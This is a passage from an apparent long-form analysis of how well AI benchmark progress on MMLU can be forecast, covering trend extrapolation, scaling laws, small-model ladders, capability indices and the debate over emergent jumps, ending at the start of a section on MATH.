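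Accuracy scores based on 38 questions partly reflect luck, which weakens their correlation with beliefs about risk. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and these beliefs would appear as about 0.3 × √0.5 ≈ 0.21. With 169 participants, the standard error is roughly 0.08, so a correlation of that size would probably have shown up, but one of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed. The result therefore counts against a strong link between accuracy and either side's view.

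Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If worried and unworried participants expect much the same in 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100.

Even a large error in forecasting MMLU scores need not change a forecast about more capable systems. The tournament defined advanced AI as a single system that could answer questions across diverse fields with high competency, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Someone who expected the game or the Turing test to take longest could have been 20 points too low on MMLU without having to revise their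 date.

### What is left to learn from the 2030 forecast

The question about MMLU in 2030 is still open, but most of what could be learned from it is already known. The best score cannot fall below o3's 93.4%, so any probability that a participant put on lower scores for 2030 was misplaced. Because some MMLU questions are flawed, the effective ceiling is about 96%, so the best score can rise by less than three points unless a model has learned some of the wrong answers in the answer key.

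Within that window, the result may depend more on which scores developers publish than on how good their models are. If no developer reports a higher score by 2030, the answer will remain 93.4% no matter how good the models become, and a no-change forecast made in 2025 would be right. A participant who predicted 98% in 2022 would then look too optimistic, even if the models of 2030 could answer every valid question on the test. The forecasting question can still show whether participants allowed for errors in the test, which few people had reason to think about in 2022.

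The tournament's other questions about 2030 are more informative. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

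## Extrapolating the best score from published results

Extending the past trend was one of the two simple rules that individual participants in the tournament failed to beat. It requires only a list of dates and published scores, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same list gets the same forecast. But people can disagree about which formula to use and which scores to include, and on MMLU those choices can change the forecast by many points.

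### Why a straight line fails

GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. The leaderboard kept with the test's code dates GPT-3 to July 2020 and Chinchilla to March 2022, so the score rose by 23.6 points in 20 months, or 1.18 points a month. The end of June 2023 was 15 months later, so a straight line gives

67.5 + 15 × 1.18 = 85.2%

This is close to GPT-4's 86.4%. But the same line gives 99.4% for mid-2024 and 113.5% for mid-2025, which is impossible.

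The line should bend at both ends. While a model is still guessing, most questions are far beyond it, and some improvement hardly changes the score. In the middle of the range, many questions are just out of reach, and the same improvement adds a lot of points. Near the top, only a few very hard or faulty questions remain. The result is an S-shaped curve, and the usual choice is the logistic curve. For a test with four options it starts at 25%, the score for blind guessing:

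score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here t is the time in months, a sets where the curve starts and b sets how fast it rises. To fit the curve, we convert each score to p, the share of the distance from 25% to 100% that the model has covered. On this curve, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise in a straight line over time. GPT-3 had covered 0.252 of the distance and Chinchilla 0.567, which gives log-odds of −1.09 and 0.27. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.36 in 20 months, or 0.068 a month. By June 2023, 15 months after Chinchilla, they should be 0.27 + 15 × 0.068 = 1.29, so p is 0.78 and the score is about 84%.

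The table also gives two variants of the curve, one that levels off at MMLU's effective ceiling of about 96% and one that starts at 0%.

| Method | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 85.2% | 99.4% | 113.5% |
| Logistic, 25% to 100% | 83.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Logistic, 25% to 96% | 82.6% | 89.6% | 93.1% |
| Logistic, 0% to 100% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| Best known score | 86.4% | 90.04% | 93.3% |

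The standard logistic curve is within three percentage points of the actual best score every year. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's median forecasts for the same dates were 83%, 88% and 93%, so a forecaster could have done almost as well as the crowd by fitting the curve to two scores.

The variant with a 96% ceiling is even closer in 2024 and 2025, but nobody had estimated that ceiling in 2022. The variant that starts at 0% matches the 2025 score to the decimal even though it is the wrong shape for a multiple-choice test, which is a good reason not to give much weight to any of these matches.

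### How little two points prove

GPT-3 and Chinchilla make a good example partly because the results that followed are now known. Starting the curve from UnifiedQA's 48.9% instead of GPT-3's score lowers the forecast for mid-2023 to 82%, while starting from Gopher raises the forecast to 90%.

In August 2021, before Chinchilla's score was published, forecasters had scores for GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, dated only eleven weeks apart on the leaderboard. These didn't establish a trend worth extending. Extending the rise between them with a straight line or a logistic curve gives about 90% for June 2022. The actual best score was 67.5%, so this forecast would have been more than twice as far off as Hypermind's. The no-change rule would have been 19 points too low.

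Two points also give no estimate of uncertainty, because a curve with two parameters passes exactly through both and leaves no scatter for estimating an interval. A forecaster in a contest that scores whole distributions still has to decide how wide to make theirs.

Having more record scores does little to show which curve fits best. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to seven successive best scores on MMLU. He compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable parameter; lower values are better. The logistic curve had the lowest value at 25.9, followed by the Gompertz curve at 26.1 and the line at 27.0.

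These differences are tiny. With so few points, statisticians also usually add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k the number of adjustable parameters. With n = 7, this adds 20 for a four-parameter curve and only 3 for a line, so the comparison would clearly favor the line. A line can't be right indefinitely, because scores have a floor and a ceiling, but the fit alone can't rule it out. Those limits are the reason to prefer an S-shaped curve.

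Krakauer's logistic curve levels off at 94%, just above o3's score. A logistic curve fitted to scores that have begun to flatten will often put the ceiling close to the latest score, whether or not the test allows higher ones.

### How records fall on other benchmarks

When a benchmark has only a short series of scores, forecasters can borrow information from other tests. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. The benchmark with the most records had only 14. They took their model from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible and a popular game can collect dozens of records.

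They measure each improvement by the change in log-odds, here without a floor for guessing. The size of improvement number t follows

ln(size) = α + β ln t + noise

For machine-learning benchmarks β is about −0.57, so the second improvement is typically 67% as large as the first and the tenth 27% as large. To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially had an average error of 10.8%, and the data aren't sufficient to distinguish the two versions.

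Their data end a month before Gopher, so MMLU's later records are a fresh test of the model. The improvements by UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and Flan-PaLM were 0.20, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.38. If MMLU's improvements declined at the typical rate, the next one should have been about 0.20, raising the record from 75.2% to 79%. GPT-4's improvement was 0.74, or 3.6 times as large. But the model allows for a lot of noise, and under it the chance of an improvement at least that large was about one in nine. The improvements after GPT-4 were smaller, at 0.35 for Gemini Ultra and then 0.09, 0.13 and 0.22 for the three OpenAI records.

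Larger jumps are rare but possible. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times the recent size happens about once in fifty.

For machine-learning benchmarks, the model predicts the size of the next improvement but not its timing, and a forecast for a particular June requires both. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. On MMLU, the wait from UnifiedQA to Gopher was about 14 months, and no later wait up to o3 was longer than about nine. If each attempt were a random draw from a fixed pool and attempts arrived at a constant rate, the waits would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. New models are evidently not draws from a fixed pool, because developers keep improving them.

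They also found that improvements were shrinking too slowly to suggest a nearby limit, and concluded that error on most benchmarks was still far above its lowest possible level. They expected progress on a benchmark to slow once error got close to that level, as it did on MMLU after GPT-4. A model fitted mainly to new benchmarks would have been little help in predicting that slowdown.

### The bias of using only record holders

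A record is the best of many results, so it is partly due to luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) describes the winner of a public challenge as "good combined with luck". If 100 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the best score will typically be about 62%, and someone who saw only that score might think the winner had some skill.

On MMLU, luck with the questions adds little to the best score. With a sampling error of about 0.25 points, the best of ten equally good models would score, on average, about 0.4 points above their true level. Luck or skill in choosing the prompt can add more. If the choice of prompt gave those ten scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be about 3 points above the average.

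The luck in a record score matters less for forecasting the record than for measuring a model's ability, because next year's record will include some luck too. But the amount of luck can change. More developers train leading models now than in 2020, and each extra attempt raises the expected maximum a little even if the typical model is no better.

A change in prompting can have a larger effect. The logistic curve above is fitted to two five-shot scores, but the best known result for 2024 comes from Gemini Ultra's vote over 32 chains of thought. The forecast of 91.8% is less than two points above that result, but more than five points above GPT-4's 86.4%, the highest five-shot score in the record. A curve fitted to five-shot scores can't predict changes in how developers test models, and here the change made the forecast look more accurate.

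Using every published score instead of only the records would give more data and reduce the role of luck. It would also bring in many small models that were never meant to set a record, so the forecaster would have to adjust for model size.

### Training compute in place of the date

Forecasters commonly extrapolate from training compute instead of the date, because scores rise partly as a result of developers increasing compute, not simply because time passes. The formula is the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of compute in place of t. A forecaster can then estimate what a model trained with ten times as much compute would score, and separately estimate when somebody will train it.

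David Owen studied this method in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that Owen fitted his curves to public models from different families, even though families can differ in how efficiently they use compute. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that Owen found performance "moderately predictable" from compute, and hardest to forecast before the steep part of the curve.

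A curve extrapolated from MMLU scores near 25%, the score expected from guessing, mostly extends noise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that versions of Gopher and Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored around 25% in all four subject groups, while the largest versions scored 60% and 67.5%. When scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, a score of 26% gives log-odds of −4.3 and a score of 27% gives −3.6. A change of prompt could easily cause this one-point difference, yet it is half as large in log-odds as the whole rise from GPT-3 to Chinchilla.

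An average over many tasks should be easier to predict than a single task, and MMLU is an average over 57 subjects. If the forecast for each subject were typically off by 10 points and these errors were independent, the plain average would be off by only 10/√57, or about 1.3 points. In practice, a better model improves in most subjects at once, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between subjects, the average would still be off by only about 5.6 points.

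Even the best curve for predicting scores from compute would leave some error, because models with the same compute can have different scores. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount, but their scores differ by 7.5 points. A curve based only on compute predicts the same score for both, so it is wrong by at least 3.75 points for at least one of them.

The more practical problem is that outsiders no longer know how much compute the leading models use. For this reason, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses only release dates. One curve predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, and another predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This two-step method came second in back-tests, in which each method had to predict known results from earlier data.

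### Predicting one score from others

Ruan and colleagues deal with the differences between families by measuring a model's general ability from its test scores. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on MMLU and other standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

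Within each family, this general measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = θ × ln(compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more out of the same compute. A second formula, an S-shaped curve shared by all families, converts ability into a score on the task the forecaster wants to predict. This lets a forecaster combine models from many developers and include models whose compute is secret.

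To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. On several of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, scores had seemed to jump unpredictably. The predictions were far more accurate than those based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the formulas extrapolated well to 20 models that came out after that and by September, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

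This is better evidence than most back-tests provide, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models. However, the method uses a model's standard scores, including MMLU, to predict how it will do on a harder task, and was never used to predict MMLU itself. It does not help forecast next year's best MMLU score, because next year's model has no scores yet. A forecaster could predict MMLU from the other tests, but would still need a forecast of general ability.

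### A combined index

Ho and colleagues provide a way to make that forecast. They work at the research institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study, and they wanted a measure of progress that would survive the saturation of any single test. Their formula puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. All these values are chosen together to bring the formula as close as possible to 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. If a model has several results on the same benchmark, only the highest is used.

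An invented example with two tests shows how the joining works. Both have a slope of 3, but the easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one a difficulty of 2.5.

| Capability of the model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.6 | 86% | 6% |
| 2.1 | 96% | 23% |
| 2.65 | 99% | 61% |

The easy test separates the two weakest models, and the hard test separates the two strongest. The formula can place all four on one scale because the models in the middle were tested on both. A model tested only on the hard test therefore gets a value comparable with that of a model tested only on the easy one years earlier. Without these shared models, it would be impossible to tell from the scores how much harder one test was than the other.

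On the real data, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force the trend to be straight. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with some benchmarks left out at random, the median rate was 0.54 a year. An S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-back scores about equally well.

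They also ran a back-test, extending the trend from the start of September 2024, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning model came out that month, and every later model that raised the frontier was also a reasoning model. One difficulty is that an acceleration is hard to recognise when it happens. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

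Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the index allows another check. It uses a different scale, on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The two models are 0.84 apart on the original study's scale, so a rise of 0.55 a year on that scale corresponds to about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, this trend gives 161 points for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, has 162.5. The conversion is rough, and Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, but the error of 1.5 points is small compared with the rise of 12.5. Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

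The index can also predict MMLU scores if the formula includes the test's floor and ceiling. Ho and colleagues mention in a footnote that guessing on a four-option test scores about 25% and that faulty questions can keep scores below 100%, but they leave both out for simplicity. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 96%, we can calculate MMLU's difficulty and slope from GPT-4's score of 86.4% and GPT-4.5's score of 90.8%. The formula then predicts 93.0% for o3, which scored 93.3%. This only shows that the curve has a plausible shape, since o3's capability is estimated from its benchmark results.

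The same curve shows why MMLU stopped being useful for tracking progress. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is further above o3 than o3 is above GPT-4. A model with that capability would score 95.8% on MMLU, only 2.5 points more than o3.

But a single number can't capture everything about a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability would suggest, and worse on a test with images. Krakauer finds signs that this problem is growing. Across MMLU, two mathematics tests and a coding test, one common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from just four models, so it could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, a general index will become worse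 at predicting the score on any particular test.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to its ceiling. If the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because the scores may still separate better models. MMLU's best scores are close enough to its ceiling of 96% that "saturated" is the better description.

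According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 has a reported MMLU score. The logistic curve through the GPT-3 and Chinchilla scores gives 98.2% for mid-2026. This is above the effective ceiling and almost certainly too high, but there is no new record to check it against.

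## Predicting one model's MMLU score before it is trained

A company that plans to train a large model has better evidence than a list of published scores. It can train small models on the same data in the same way, measure how they improve with size, and extend that trend to the large one. OpenAI and Meta both did this for flagship models, though neither published a forecast for MMLU. The usual method has two steps, because another quantity improves more smoothly with size than the test score does.

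### From small runs to a test score

The smooth quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The developer first fits a curve to the small models' losses and uses it to predict the large model's loss, then fits a second curve that converts a loss into a test score.

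Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on MMLU. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They measured the loss on the correct answers to MMLU's own questions, per byte of text. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, their first curve is

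loss = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training text grows. The 0.45 remains however large both become. The second curve is

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × (loss − 0.62)))

One of the two target models had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The first curve gives it a loss of 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the second converts this to an accuracy of about 51.5%. The published constants used here are rounded, and the forecast made with the unrounded ones was closer, missing the real score of about 49% by 0.6 points. For the other model, with 13.2 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, the forecast was off by 0.3 points. Training the whole ladder took 3.2% of the compute used to train the smaller target and 1.3% of that used for the larger.

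These errors are impressively small, but they make the method look a little better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues compared several versions of it on the same two models, and this version did best on MMLU. The two models' actual scores are also only about two points apart, so the second accurate forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. The best model on the ladder already scored about 36%, so the forecast did not have to extrapolate very far.

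Extrapolating further made the forecasts less accurate. When they cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the smaller target's, the error on MMLU grew to about 6 points. They also used the full ladder to predict a model with 32 billion parameters, and list three tests on which the forecast was within 3 points. MMLU isn't among them, though it was on the corresponding list for the smaller targets. The formulas are another reason for caution, because even with unlimited parameters and data, the loss they predict never falls below 0.45, which corresponds to a score of 77%. That score shouldn't be taken as a real limit on what such models can do.

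MMLU was also one of the easier tests to predict. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same ladder missed by 10 and 11 points. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts were worse on tests where a small model's loss varied a lot between saved copies. MMLU results vary little, probably in part because the test has 14,042 questions, compared with 1,172 in ARC Challenge.

### What OpenAI and Meta predicted

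OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were about code. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report*, shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The report's graph shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

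The report gives an MMLU result but no prediction of it. HumanEval is better suited to this kind of prediction because a model can attempt each problem many times. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 100, the developer can see progress. On MMLU, two models that weak would probably both score about 25%.

Meta used the two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes small training runs of up to 10²² operations, while the 405-billion model took 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as many. Meta first related compute to the loss on correct answers, then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The paper shows a forecast for ARC Challenge, which was slightly too low, but none for MMLU.

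Meta predicted accuracy on ARC Challenge well, while the ladder failed there despite being much less ambitious. One likely reason is that Meta included its older Llama 2 models when it fitted the second curve. Those models had used far more compute than the small runs, so they provided data on accuracy at low loss. Bhagia and colleagues had to extrapolate that part of the curve from small models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ladder's first step also went wrong on ARC Challenge.

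### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. To illustrate the difference, the table gives the probabilities that a small model and two possible larger ones assign to the four options of an invented question.

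| | Small model | Larger model, case 1 | Larger model, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strongest wrong option | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Other two options | 0.25 and 0.23 | 0.23 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.17 |
| Loss on the right option | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Mark for the question | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the probability of the right option rises by 0.06 and that of the most likely wrong option falls by 0.01, which changes the model's answer from wrong to right. If the probabilities change steadily as the model grows, they cross at about 0.274, a little over halfway through the change. The score on the question stays at 0 until that point and then jumps to 1, while the loss falls throughout. In the second case, the loss falls by exactly as much but the model still gets the question wrong, so even a perfect forecast of the loss could not distinguish the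 two cases.

As models grow, they often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer's text from 1% to 2%, while the total for the three wrong answers rises from 3% to 8%. The loss improves, but the right answer's share of the four options' total probability drops from 25% to 20%.

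Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That fell to 40% of questions when they used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

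Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a whole test, since moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the score with no natural opposite change to cancel it. But their correlations are for single questions, and a total over thousands of questions can rise smoothly even if each question is erratic. In the ladder experiment, about 1,400 saved copies of the small models fell close to a single curve relating loss to MMLU accuracy. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also had at most 13 billion parameters, so many probably scored near guessing level on MMLU, where scores are a poor measure of ability.

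Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by predicting a loss that includes the wrong options. On average across their eight tests, this made the second step more accurate. It also made the first step harder, and the complete forecasts for MMLU were off by 9.0 and 10.4 points. This loss varies within a narrow range, so a small error in predicting it causes a large error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a fall in this loss from 0.69 to 0.65 could raise a model's accuracy from chance to 83%.

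### The dispute over sudden jumps

If the mark on one question can flip from 0 to 1 as models get larger, perhaps the marks on many questions can flip at about the same model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, and concludes that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the results of small models. MMLU is one of its examples, because GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models scored at about chance level when trained with about 10²² operations and far better with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

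That evidence can't show how sudden the change was. Training the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 2.3 × 10²² operations and training the 175-billion-parameter version took 3.1 × 10²³, about 13 times as many, with no version in between. A steady climb over that range would have produced the same two scores.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a more general objection, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. They claimed that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" and that smoother measures reveal gradual progress. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it solves 3% of the sums. At 80% it solves 33%, and at 95% it solves 77%. The score seems to jump suddenly even though the skill has grown gradually. They allowed that some genuine jumps might exist, as *Evidence of Phase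 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

Part of their case was a survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, in which most measures showed no jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions their criterion for a jump, under which scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted.

On MMLU, smoother measures than accuracy did not remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared-error measure of the same probabilities. Like accuracy, both stayed flat until the model's loss on general text fell below a threshold, then improved. Two other groups, whose methods are described below, found the same with their own measures.

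Changing how the question is asked removes the early period in which models only guess. In the ladder experiment, Bhagia and colleagues put each of the four answers after the question separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Scored this way, even models with around a billion parameters do better than guessing, and accuracy rises smoothly. When they listed the options together and asked for a letter, as MMLU normally does, the two large models guessed for a while, then improved rapidly, then slowly.

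The rapid phase came after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. Multiplying steps, tokens per step and parameters gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations for one and 1.3 × 10²² for the other. Both figures are close to the level below which GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. Small models apparently learn some of the answers before they learn to match them to letters. The jump is real in the format that the official score uses, but it makes the gain in knowledge look more sudden than it is.

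The lettered format also limits the ladder, because none of the ladder's models did better than guessing on it. To predict lettered scores, Bhagia and colleagues had to use saved copies of the large models, taken up to about halfway through training for one model and a quarter of the way through for the other. These forecasts were within 0.3 and 0.4 points of the actual scores. Such a forecast requires a partly trained model, so a developer could use it to decide whether to finish a training run but not whether to start one.

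### Seeing past the guessing stage

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict when a model's MMLU score will rise above the 25% expected from guessing. When they briefly trained a weak model on MMLU questions, its score rose above 25% at an earlier stage, and training on more questions made this happen earlier still. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models, but only the 3-billion-parameter version, whose score never rose above chance without this extra training. They fitted a curve to the points where the score began to rise for different numbers of training questions, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Since MMLU has no training set, they trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on the validation questions.

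The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions showed the actual turning point. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the right loss, or about a 10% change in the typical probability of the next token. On MMLU, they succeeded using models trained with about 10²² operations, while the weakest model past the turning point had used 4.3 times as many. Predicting that far ahead is useful, but OpenAI's HumanEval forecast reached a thousandfold ahead. The method also predicts only the turning point, not the score a much larger model will reach.

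Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of progress hidden by the flat average. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions by how well the models below the jump did on them. As those models grew, their scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while their scores on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out in the average until both turned upward.

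One of their hard questions is about which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The small models assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the right option and 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". A somewhat better model may make this mistake more often, because it has learned the physics but still fails to account for the negation.

The forecasting method fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averages the two, and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this followed the jump better than an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy, though I would not rely on it heavily.

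Its curve for the hard questions was too low and its curve for the easy ones was too high, so the average was accurate only because the two errors cancelled out. Wu and Lo also chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the patterns.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) also groups questions and keeps those whose results improve predictably with scale, which include most questions in MMLU-Pro. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead gives small models varying amounts of help with each question. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so even a model that fails without help provides usable data. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve, but these figures cover a range of benchmarks, not MMLU in particular.

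### How far to trust these forecasts

The most sceptical assessment is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which re-examined models from two earlier projects. In most cases, it found no predictable relation between scale and test results, even when the training data stayed the same. Some results got worse with scale, some showed no trend and some jumped suddenly. It limits this conclusion to current practice and leaves open that better techniques could help. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

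A weakness of the second step is that two models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on a test, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. Differences in training data seem to be a major cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that loss and ability correspond closely as long as the data stays fixed, even if the model's size or design changes. The OpenLLaMA models fit this. The second version differed from the first only in its training data, yet it began scoring above chance on MMLU at a higher loss on the same reference text. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would reach that point first.

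The ladder met this condition, since its small and large models had the same mix of data. That and the size of the test probably explain much of its success on MMLU. Developers often want to improve the data between the small runs and the large one, but doing so makes the prediction less reliable.

A forecast from only part of the test would be riskier. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) measures how well the score on one subject predicts the overall MMLU score. The typical error is 1.2 points for high school psychology and 1.7 for astronomy. For professional law, the largest subject, it is 9.8 points, and the subject's score explains none of the variation in the overall score.

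Developers often want to know which of two data mixes will give the better large model, rather than its exact score. For that, the small models trained on each mix only have to score in the right order. A method could predict scores several points too low for every mix and still pick the best one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore measures ranking separately from score prediction, by checking whether models with as few as 60 million parameters rank data mixes in the same way as models with a billion.

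### Why this does not give the best score

A forecast of the record depends on whether each model's score will be published in time, as well as on the score itself. Suppose the record is 75% and three companies are training models that will score 80%, 84% and 87%. A forecaster knows these scores but thinks they have independent chances of 90%, 50% and 30% of being published by 30 June.

| Best score on 30 June | How it comes about | Probability |
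|---|---|---|
| 87% | The third company publishes | 30% |
| 84% | The second publishes, the third doesn't | 35% |
| 80% | Only the first publishes | 31.5% |
| 75% | Nobody publishes | 3.5% |

The median is 84%, and the 90% interval runs from 80% to 87%. Even with perfect knowledge of every model, the interval is seven points wide, many times the ladder's errors. In practice, the forecaster would also have to guess which models companies are training. OpenAI could have run a ladder for GPT-4, but public forecasters in 2022 didn't have the small models or know the size of the large one, and even OpenAI could not have been sure what Google would release.

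The method also predicts a different kind of score from those that set recent records. The ladder's targets were base models that had not finished pretraining, and they answered without written reasoning. GPT-4's record also came from a base model, so a similar forecast might have worked there. Later records relied on chains of thought or extra training in reasoning, and a curve from small base models to a large one leaves out whatever these add.

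## How forecasts of MMLU compare with forecasts of mathematics benchmarks

In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MMLU score the following June to be 57.1%, and the result was ten points higher. In the same contest, their median forecast for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was 12.7%. The result was 50.3%, almost 38 points higher. In the next round, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The same people forecast both benchmarks on the same dates, so the difference in error must come partly from how the best scores on the two benchmarks changed.

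### What MATH tests

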